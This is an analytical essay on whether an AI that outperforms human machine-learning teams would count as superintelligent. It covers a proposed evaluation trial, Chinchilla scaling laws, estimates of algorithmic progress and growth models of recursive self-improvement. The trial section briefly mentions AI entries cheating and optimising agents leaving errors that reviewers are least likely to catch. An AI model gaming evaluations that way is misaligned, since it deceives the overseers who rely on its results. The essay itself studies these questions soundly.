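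At $500,000 a year each, ten researchers cost $2.5 million for six months, which leaves $7.5 million for experiments. At $3 per GPU-hour, that buys 2.5 million hours, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the throughput assumed earlier for ASI-Arch. The AI can split its $10 million between thinking and experiments in any proportion. The evaluators would have to charge the market price for its thinking. Otherwise, a company could give its own AI an advantage by running it at a loss.

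The AI and the human teams need the same software and records of past experiments. If the AI comes from a laboratory that has kept its best methods secret, the human teams should see those methods too. The human teams also need a fixed set of tools, such as any AI assistant released at least a year before the trial. If the evaluators could add six entries in which people work with the new AI, they could run the human obsolescence test at the same time.

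Each entry would include a recipe, the code, a trained model and a theory of why the recipe works. The theory would have to predict the results of training runs that nobody has done, and the evaluators would then carry out those runs. They would also test the models on new problems kept offline throughout the trial and inspect the logs for cheating. Any entry that cheated would count as a loss, under a rule announced in advance.

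The judges should not know which entries came from people. Removing names would not be enough, because AI-written papers often have a recognisable style, and the ones in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were dense and full of hedges. Editors could rewrite every report in one format and ask the judges to guess whether a person or an AI produced it. If the judges were right about half the time, the rewriting would have hidden the source. The judges would still miss some errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimising agents tends to leave the kinds of mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch. An independent team should therefore repeat the main experiments instead of relying on the reports.

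The evaluators would then test the recipes at large scale, since the best recipe for small networks may not be the best for large ones. Training one model with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million GPU-hours and cost about $21 million, so training all twelve entries would cost about $250 million. The whole trial would cost roughly $370 million. By the same arithmetic, a single run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1 billion, so the evaluators might do runs that large only for the best recipe from each side.

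If the evaluators paired each AI run with one human team and the AI won all six contests, chance would be an unlikely explanation. An AI that was only as good as the human teams would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six. The AI would need to win on both theories and models to meet the definition. The result would apply only to teams as good as the ones that took part, and the strongest laboratories might refuse to lend their best people for six months or to reveal their methods to a competitor.

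Six months would still be too short for some kinds of research. A team that spent the time on a question that would yield important results two years later would lose to one that made a safe improvement of 5%. The evaluators could publish every entry and check two years later which ideas other researchers had adopted. That would give them some evidence of how fruitful the ideas were, but the AI they had tested would be long out of date by then.

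## How this differs from general capability scaling

Capability scaling means running an existing training recipe with more compute, parameters and data. It can produce a better AI model without any new research, and much of AI's recent progress has come from it. An AI that meets the research-based definition has to find better recipes, which is why the trial described in the previous section gives every entry the same budget. Scaling and research are hard to separate, though, because some recipes are better only at a large scale.

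### A scaling law, step by step

The scaling law in the earlier comparison of two recipes had a single input, compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller one, with separate terms for parameters and data, to the results of more than 400 language models, which had 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

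- L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A / N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B / D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on only D tokens. B and β play the same roles as A and α.

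In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) corrected the five constants. They recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original values were off because the 2022 team's fitting program had stopped too early, as that team has confirmed.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
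| Original fit, 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected fit, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The constants determine how a developer should divide compute between a bigger network and more text. The original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter and the corrected one about 20. The 2022 team had in fact used 20 for its own model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives these losses for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data:

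- Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739
- Ten times larger in both: 1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.8862

The second model takes 100 times as much compute by the 6 × N × D rule. Its loss is only 4% lower, but E makes up most of the loss. The part above E falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. Another tenfold increase in both N and D would lower the loss by 0.039, less than half as much as the first increase did.

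The formula is an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) tests a modified version that, on one set of training runs, made errors about a third as large as the original's when predicting networks bigger than those it was fitted to. Far beyond the fitted range, it was hardly better than the original. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 to 1 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that many developers train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run.

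### Moving along a curve and finding a better one

For any one recipe, the formula gives a curve that shows the loss falling as compute grows. Scaling up moves a laboratory along this curve, while finding a better recipe changes the constants and therefore the curve itself.

Suppose a new recipe lowers both A and B by 10%. If developers divide their compute optimally, the part of the loss above E is proportional to C^(−0.178), where C is compute and 0.178 is αβ / (α + β). A laboratory with the old recipe could then reach the same loss by using 0.9^(−1/0.178), or about 1.8, times the compute. No one could tell from the finished model's loss alone whether the improvement came from a better recipe or more compute.

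Deciding how to scale can also be research, as when DeepMind found a better way to use the compute it already had. It had trained a model called Gopher with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Its later model, Chinchilla, used the same compute to train a network a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The corrected formula gives losses of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla.

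### Effective compute

If a better recipe is worth extra compute, one can count it as such, which is what effective compute does. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute from three factors:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Each year, better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, developers spend about 2.5 times as much, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third. Together these give roughly 10-fold growth a year, rounded down from about 11, which is described as a conservative estimate with considerable uncertainty. Anthropic used a figure of about 35-fold a year in its safety policy, more than three times as high.

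Only the last factor is algorithmic progress, and it is the one that an AI researcher would raise directly. Suppose such an AI raised it from 3 to 30:

1.5 × 2.5 × 30 = 112.5

The figure of 30 illustrates how the factors combine and is not a forecast. The resulting 112.5-fold growth is less dramatic than it looks, because growth compounds and the present rate would achieve about as much in two years (11.25² ≈ 127). An AI that made the algorithmic factor ten times larger would therefore roughly double the overall pace of growth in effective compute.

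Multiplying the factors also assumes that each does its work regardless of the others. The evidence on algorithmic progress gives reason to doubt this.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually estimate how much AI models have improved, subtract what extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Any other cause of improvement that they forget to subtract gets counted as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists measure productivity as the growth that labour and capital don't account for.

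The most detailed recent estimate starts by giving every AI model a single ability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between its ability c and the benchmark's difficulty d:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here, s is how sharply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. With s = 2, a model whose ability is one unit higher scores 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This lets researchers compare models that were never run on the same test, as long as other models link the tests by having been run on more than one of them. Epoch AI uses the method, with a different scale and continually updated data, for its Epoch Capabilities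 Index.

Next, Ho and colleagues separated compute from recipes with the equation

c = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much ability a given increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which used one recipe at four sizes. The average was 0.168. For the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

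The plausible range runs from 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. If extra compute adds little ability, better recipes must explain more of the progress. The estimate of k was 0.20 from one LLaMA generation and 0.12 from another. Since k divides an exponent, this small difference matters a lot. If b rises by 0.3 a year, k = 0.20 implies a factor of about 4.5, and k = 0.12 implies about 12. Ho and colleagues distrust the lower estimate but had no strong reason to exclude it.

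Other estimates differ because they measure other things. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study led by Ho, put the gain for language models at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and could account for about 3,360-fold.

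| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | about 1.7 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | language models, 2012–2023 | about 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | the same period, against a 2012-style network | about 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | compute for a fixed ability | about 6 times (1 to 50) |
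| Ho and colleagues, best recipes of their time | compute for a fixed ability | about 9 times (3 to 40) |

In the effective-compute calculation, effective compute grows 3.75-fold a year with an algorithmic factor of 1 and almost 190-fold with a factor of 50. The illustrative 30 lies inside that range. A jump from 3 to 30 could still be visible, because new models' ability scores would start to rise faster whatever the true value of k.

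All these figures also leave out some kinds of progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data sets, although they cite a September 2026 article by Patel and Han whose title attributes most pretraining progress to data. They also exclude reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They cite an estimate that this reasoning is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost more to run. A ratio of compute also can't easily express progress that makes something possible for the first time. The 2020 study notes that an older method would often have needed an astronomical amount of compute to achieve a new ability, so the study's 44-fold figure may be a large underestimate.

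### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes since the older type of network, including the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

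This is far short of thousands, but the advantage of one change, from LSTMs to transformers, grew with scale. Many language models before transformers were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running memory. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so the gap keeps widening.

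Extending the curves to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. Dividing compute as Chinchilla did, rather than as an earlier scaling law advised, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else in the calculation multiplies it by another 2.6. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. However, the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold estimate relies on a very long extrapolation and could change a lot if the curves bend.

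*Algorithmic progress in language models* had reached the opposite conclusion. When it let the scaling exponents improve over time, the improvement was negligible. That study used hundreds of real models, but in historical data newer recipes and larger budgets arrive together, so it is hard to tell what each contributed. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem, but only at tiny sizes. Neither study shows how large the effect is at the scale of today's leading models.

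If the effect is real, algorithmic progress depends partly on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows this with a deliberately extreme formula:

ability = min(Q, T) × T

Suppose the quality of the available recipes, Q, is 100 and the training compute, T, is 10, so ability is 10 × 10 = 100. A researcher who raises Q to 1,000 does not increase ability, because the laboratory lacks the compute to benefit. If the laboratory raises T to 100 and keeps the old recipes, ability rises to 10,000. Dividing ability by compute, which is the usual method, would then show a tenfold gain from algorithms even though nobody improved an algorithm that year.

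Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the model used as a reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same design. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but no more efficient when measured against an ordinary transformer. A laboratory that only bought more chips could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress by comparing its models with an LSTM.

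This blurs the distinction between scaling and research but doesn't remove it. Someone still had to invent the transformer, and no realistic budget would have turned an LSTM into one. Small experiments may not reveal the advantage of such a design, so an AI researcher would need large experiments as well as good ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that this pattern may exist partly because researchers expected budgets to grow and so favoured recipes that work at large scale. If budgets stopped growing, researchers or an AI might look for gains that don't depend on scale.

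### What a model can do and what it can make

Scaling laws describe how good a trained model is, but the research-based definition concerns the ability to create such models. Chinchilla was a better model than Gopher, but it did not design anything. Researchers at DeepMind worked out how to train it. A very low loss therefore does not show that a model could do the work of the laboratory that trained it.

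The two abilities can come apart in either direction:

| | Worse than expert teams at AI research | Better than expert teams at AI research |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited breadth** | Stockfish, the chess program | R, the imagined researcher who negotiates badly |
| **Broad ability** | Claude Opus 4.8, whose two research papers human experts rejected | an imagined AI that meets both the research-based and the all-domain definitions |

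Both systems in the right-hand column are imaginary. Scaling has helped make language models much broader, and people who expect it to produce superintelligence think it will eventually make the models better researchers than experts too.

### What a rising capability index shows

A rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index is some evidence that AI models are getting better at research. Ho and colleagues found that ability scores predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85 (a perfect fit is 1), compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks with enough data. METR measures time horizons partly on machine-learning engineering tasks, so a model with a higher index can probably do more of the work that research requires.

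The evidence is weaker for the parts of research that have no known correct answers to check against. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably favour domains such as mathematics and reasoning. A model could score higher on the index by answering harder exam questions without getting better at choosing a problem or abandoning a bad idea.

A single capability index also hides differences between models. Several Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. An Epoch AI researcher found a second pattern in the same kind of data, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness". Two models with the same index could therefore differ in how useful they are in a laboratory. Weighting the index towards programming and experiments would help, but the missing skills would still need benchmarks.

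A faster rise in the index might be a sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such acceleration on simulated data in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any change. In real data, it detected a near doubling in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Ho and colleagues link the faster progress to reasoning models, although the change came several months before these appeared. AI systems were far from doing research on their own in 2024, so a sudden acceleration doesn't by itself show that an AI has become a good researcher.

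### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes by which AI might progress from AGI, at the level of a median human, to their very demanding version of ASI. The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can help the others.

| Route | What changes | How it relates to the research-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | more compute, larger models, more data | might produce an AI that meets it |
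| Paradigm shift | a fundamentally new architecture or way of training | might produce such an AI, and such an AI might discover the next one |
| Multi-agent collectives | many AI agents work as an organisation | might meet it as a group, since the definition doesn't require a single intellect |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems improve the next AI systems | uses the ability that the definition describes |

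The definition depends on what an AI can do, not on how it was made. An AI that outperforms the experts would qualify even if a laboratory made it by scaling an existing training method a thousandfold, without any new research.

Recursive improvement comes closest to the definition because AI does the AI R&D. Genewein and colleagues divide it into three mechanisms. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors, produce data and tools that later systems learn from, or specialise and divide up their work. Designing a new AI model belongs mainly to the first. An AI could contribute through the other two without much research ability, for example by solving millions of exercises that its successor then trains on.

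Scaling is also easier to forecast than a paradigm shift, because people can extrapolate from its past results. A paradigm shift is close to impossible to predict, since predicting one in detail would mean already having the idea. Genewein and colleagues distinguish such shifts from gradual changes to present methods, such as models that keep learning while in use, and think some of these gradual changes will be necessary even for AGI.

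### Whether scaling alone would be enough

The case for scaling begins with its record. As developers have added compute over many orders of magnitude, loss has fallen predictably, and abilities that nobody trained for separately have improved. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Genewein and colleagues connect this with search. If learning is a search through possible theories and planning a search through possible futures, more compute allows more of both.

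Genewein and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that would learn any computable task as well as possible on average, though no computer could run it. AIXI combines a perfect predictor with planning. A large language model is an imperfect predictor trained on a huge variety of text, and making it larger brings it closer to the ideal. If developers add planning, nothing known in theory stops the combination from reaching ASI. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and the theory doesn't specify how much compute the approach would take, so it could require more chips than anyone will ever build.

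Estimates of k give a rough idea of how much compute scaling alone would require. GPT-5 has an ability score of 2.65 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, and their trend reaches about 4.4 in October 2028. By their central estimate of k, 0.168, a laboratory that kept its 2025 recipe would need e^((4.4 − 2.65)/0.168), or about 33,000, times the compute to reach 4.4. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, this would take seven and a half years instead of three. The required increase is about 6,000 times if k is 0.20 and about 2 million times if k is 0.12. A score of 4.4 measures only benchmark performance, and it may fall short of what research requires.

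One argument against relying on scaling alone is that brute-force search fails at almost every interesting problem. Faster computers helped chess programs, but the programs also needed ways to ignore most of the possible moves. Genewein and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs come largely from searching more efficiently. Research laboratories have the same difficulty, since there are far more possible recipes than anyone could test. A larger network might learn to ignore the bad ones, because the skill of judging which ideas are promising partly shows in what researchers write. But papers record successes more fully than failures, so the skill may be hard to learn from text.

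Data are another obstacle. Scaling Chinchilla's parameters and training data tenfold takes 14 trillion tokens, and a second tenfold increase in both takes 140 trillion. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Developers can replace some of it with AI-generated data, particularly where a program can check the result. In AI research, small training runs can supply such data, but large runs cost too much to supply many examples.

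Part of the disagreement is about what counts as scaling. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that present methods, including fine-tuning and extra thinking time, won't be enough for AGI. The missing abilities include learning continually and making robust decisions over long periods, both of which a researcher needs. Yet many developers expect to add these abilities through new stages of training, which also take more compute. The claim that scaling will be enough is much stronger if "scaling" includes these new stages than if it only means using more compute with the same methods.

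The time horizons of Anthropic's models grew rapidly between 2024 and 2026, but the company changed both its recipes and its compute, so the historical evidence doesn't separate their effects. Ho and colleagues' central estimates are that better recipes added about 0.30 units of ability a year and more compute added about 0.23, which means scaling provided somewhat less than half of the progress. That split is subject to all the uncertainty in k, and it applies to benchmarks in general.

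A more direct test would be to train models of five or six sizes, from small to very large, using the same recipe, and give them all the same research tasks. If research ability rose steadily with size, one could estimate how much compute an AI would need to outperform an expert team. If it levelled off while exam scores kept rising, that would be good evidence that something besides scale was missing. The tasks would have to include choosing a problem, and the small models might fail all of them, leaving only one or two points for fitting a curve.

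## Whether the best AI researcher would be, or would become, superintelligent

Suppose a laboratory makes an AI that outperforms every team of machine-learning researchers. Someone who calls this AI superintelligent could mean that being the best at AI research is enough to count as superintelligence, which is largely a question of how to define the word. They could also mean that the AI would soon build other AIs that surpass people at everything else, which is a prediction and might be false.

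### Better than every machine-learning team, but not the biologists

The case that the best AI researcher would be superintelligent is that research uses most of what people mean by intelligence. Someone who makes a new AI model has to read widely, do mathematics, write software, plan months ahead, weigh conflicting evidence and admit mistakes. It is hard to imagine a system that does all this better than a laboratory's best staff but is helpless at everything else. People who do well on one kind of test of mental ability also usually do well on others.

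But that correlation doesn't have to hold for machines. Machine learning is unusually easy for a machine to practise because the work happens in software, a program can score many of the results, and a small experiment takes minutes. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects "narrow superintelligence" in fields like this, where an AI can generate unlimited training data and check its answers without waiting for people or the physical world. He thinks it already exists in games and is now arriving in the most formal parts of mathematics. Experimental science and skilled physical work offer none of these advantages. Persuasion might lag too, but it is a weaker example because language models learn from human writing and can practise on millions of users.

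An AI might outperform every team of machine-learning researchers but no team of biologists. It would meet the research-based definition if "theories" means theories of machine learning, but not if it means theories in every science. It would not meet the all-domain definition in either case, because biology is too large to count as one of a few exceptions.

Whether an AI that outperforms AI researchers but not biologists is superintelligent in some deeper sense depends on why it does worse in biology. An experiment on a small network might take half an hour, and an experiment on ageing in mice three months. Someone who ran one experiment after another for five years could finish 87,600 of the network experiments but only 20 of the mouse experiments. An AI that needed a thousand experiments to learn what a person learns from twenty could run plenty in machine learning but far too few in biology.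 Its success at AI research would not show how little it learned from each experiment.

But the AI might lose only because it had no laboratory, or because the biologists had years of unpublished records. Evaluators could test this by giving both sides the same records, technicians and twenty experiments. If the AI then won, its earlier loss would have been due to a lack of resources. If it still lost, it would lack an ability that most people would expect a superintelligence to have.

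So whether the first claim is true of a machine depends on the definition of superintelligence, but the prediction in the second claim doesn't depend on what the machine is called.

### Good's argument in five premises

Good expected his ultraintelligent machine to design better machines until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind," a line that CSET quotes. He assumed the machine could do everything from the start, so he didn't need to show that skill at designing AI leads to skill in other fields.

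The philosopher David Chalmers examined the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) and allowed for a narrower starting point. He imagined an ability, G, that helps its possessor create systems with more of G. An explosion in G then produces an explosion in some other ability, H, only if H tends to rise along with G. When G is skill at AI research, the argument needs five premises:

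1. Designing AI models is an intellectual task that a machine could do.
2. Some AI does it better than the best human teams.
3. That AI can make a successor that is better still at designing AI models, and the successor can do the same.
4. Improvements don't become harder to find so quickly that the process stalls.
5. Better AI research also leads to AI that is better in other fields.

If all five are true, AI eventually surpasses people at nearly everything. For this to happen soon, each round of improvement also has to be short.

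### Designing a better designer

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, challenged the first premise in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a brain, a body, an environment and above all a civilisation, with its languages, books, tools and other people. He thought no single human brain could design something more intelligent than itself, because that takes billions of brains working over many generations, and that the same would be true of a machine with a superhuman brain.

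Chollet's objection is a good one against the idea of a single brilliant AI working in isolation. But an AI model trained on a large part of civilisation's writing starts with much of what he says a brain lacks, and a laboratory can run many copies of the model and give them all the laboratory's software. An AI that outperforms whole teams has already overcome the disadvantage he describes.

The second premise is true by assumption here, since the question is what such an AI would do next. A sceptic can still doubt that any AI will satisfy it. One possibility experts discussed at CSET's July 2025 workshop on automated AI R&D was an "expanding pie", in which AI takes over some research tasks and people discover that further progress needs new kinds of contributions that AI can't yet make. Research might then speed up a great deal and still depend on people.

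Naam uses OpenAI's records to argue that AI is a long way from doing all of a researcher's job. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. A ten-hour project might contain forty steps of that length. An agent that completed each step correctly 86% of the time and never fixed its mistakes would finish the project about once in 400 attempts (0.86⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0024).

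Real agents do repair some mistakes, and a person may step in to improve work that would have been adequate anyway. Naam's comparison with benchmarks is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's models reached 80% success on research tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores would predict that success rate on tasks of about four hours. He grants that the two sets of tasks differ, but a sixteenfold gap is a reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of research ability.

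The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI models improved abruptly, because much of the progress in both comes from working very persistently on problems nobody has had time for. His argument fits optimisation, such as making training code faster. It fits less well where checking a result takes a full-size training run, because each attempt is expensive.

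A sceptic about the third premise could accept that an AI beats every team but deny that it can make something better than itself. Chollet pointed out that no intelligent entity we know of has ever done so. If the second premise is true, however, people will have built an AI that is better than they are at building AI, which is an exception to Chollet's generalisation. Chalmers thought the next step depended on whether the method that produced the AI was "extendible", meaning that people or machines could improve it to get more intelligent systems. Parents can't do much to improve the method by which having children produces intelligent beings, but a training recipe has hundreds of parts that a better designer could change.

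The improvement might still be uneven. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, shows how this would turn an explosion into a "growth spurt". Suppose that training consists of two necessary processes that each take half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total compute to 55% of the original, and making it a hundred times as efficient reduces it to 50.5%. The total stays above 50% however efficient that process becomes. An AI that outperforms teams at the whole job would not start with this weakness, but it could develop if the AI's successors improved faster in some parts of research than in others.

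### Whether improvements get harder too quickly

The fourth premise is the most disputed. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, because researchers find the easy ones first. Computer chips are the standard example. The industry now needs more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling transistor density every two years.

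A simple growth model shows what this objection has to establish. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a laboratory can get out of a fixed amount of compute, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

θ is a constant. The exponent λ, as before, describes how progress depends on the amount of research effort, and β describes how much harder improvements become as A rises. If people do the research and their number stays the same, R is constant, so growth slows whenever β is above zero.

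If AI does the research, R changes too. A laboratory whose software is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A, and the model becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, growth is proportional to A^0.2, so it becomes 15% faster each time A doubles (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). If β is 0.8 instead, growth is proportional to A^(−0.2), so progress continues but becomes 13% slower with each doubling.

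So far, researchers have been the only research input in the model. Suppose instead that compute for experiments supplies half of the research input, and that the laboratory can't get more chips. Doubling A then doubles the AI labour but not the compute, so R rises only in proportion to A^0.5. The exponent on A falls from 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4) to −0.1 (0.3 − 0.4). Growth slows by 7% with each doubling of A, even though β is as low as in the favourable case.

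The table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take if the first took six months.

| λ | β | Fixed compute | Exponent on A | Growth after A doubles | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | not needed | 0.2 | 15% faster | 35 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | not needed | 0 | unchanged | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | half of research input | −0.1 | 7% slower | 84 months |
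| 0.6 | 0.8 | not needed | −0.2 | 13% slower | 121 months |

In the first row, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so the times add up to a finite total and A becomes infinite after about 46 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition, in which growth keeps speeding up without additional inputs from outside.

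Nothing physical becomes infinite, which is one reason to distrust the prediction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives another. It argues that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that these models neglect the generation time, which is how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. If every generation takes at least six months to train, only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Suppose that the first improves software 2-fold, the next 4-fold, then 8-fold and 16-fold. At six months each, these four generations would improve software about a thousandfold in two years. That is faster than exponential growth, but it never becomes infinite. It would still be enough for AI to overtake people, so ruling out infinite growth does little to support scepticism about superintelligence.

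### What the chip example shows

Thorstad's evidence establishes that β is above zero, but the argument for acceleration requires only that β be smaller than λ. The chip industry is a surprising example of this. When growth is steady, the model implies that

λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the density of chips doubled about twenty times, while the research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density (λ / β near 5), even though ideas in chip design became much harder to find. If denser chips had done the research themselves, as AI software might, progress would have accelerated. But chip density is easier to double than the ability to do research.

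Thorstad's second argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly steady gains in abilities such as playing chess, so a thousandfold improvement in hardware or software may not make a machine anything like a thousand times as intelligent. This is a fair criticism of anyone who equates such improvements with gains in intelligence. The model can avoid the problem because it doesn't require a scale of intelligence. It requires only a measure of how much faster research goes when A rises, which a laboratory could obtain.

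The limit on compute may be a more serious obstacle. Forethought's case for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly improves its own software without any growth in hardware, depends on AI labour making up for the shortage of chips. Better software helps somewhat, because it lets researchers run more experiments of a given size on the same chips, but this advantage disappears if the experiments that matter are always near the size of the largest models. Economists have tried to use laboratories' responses to changing prices to estimate how well labour can substitute for experimental compute in AI R&D, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

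Laboratories can also buy more chips as more capable AI earns them more revenue. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add that research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. In their model, automation strengthens these spillovers and offsets diminishing returns, so explosive growth becomes more likely when several sectors automate research together. But factories and power stations take years to build, so this larger feedback loop is slower than one confined to software. Politics can slow it further. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

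### Estimates of the feedback

For software, estimates of λ / β lie on both sides of 1. In their 2025 report for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2, at which progress accelerates, and a range from 0.4, at which it slows, to 3.6. They thought it about 60% likely that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. Their estimates draw on a few areas of software with usable data and on a good deal of judgement.

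Cunningham and colleagues start with λ / β = 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They then replace the assumption that R rises in proportion to A with two quantities that someone could measure. Progress accelerates without outside help if

(λ / β) × u × 6.5 > 1

Here, u is the fractional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when effective compute rises by a factor of about 2.7, estimated from past models. With λ / β = 1, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to pass this test, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic more than about 15% more productive at research.

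To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in their output, which comes to 9% a point over the 16 points between the two models (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). A gain of 15% a point would have multiplied their output by more than nine. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, even if the staff estimate is right. They also expect u to rise, because recent generations of AI have helped research much more than early ones did.

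The conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. The same paper cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year counting every stage of making a model, compared with 3-fold for the first long stage alone. Research effort could also have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The next table repeats the calculation with other values.

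| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | λ / β | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.5 | 32% |

In the second row, the staff estimate of 9% is already high enough for acceleration to sustain itself. In the third row, it is less than 1/3 of what's needed. The calculation is therefore useful for deciding what laboratories should measure, but it gives little reason to be confident that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't started.

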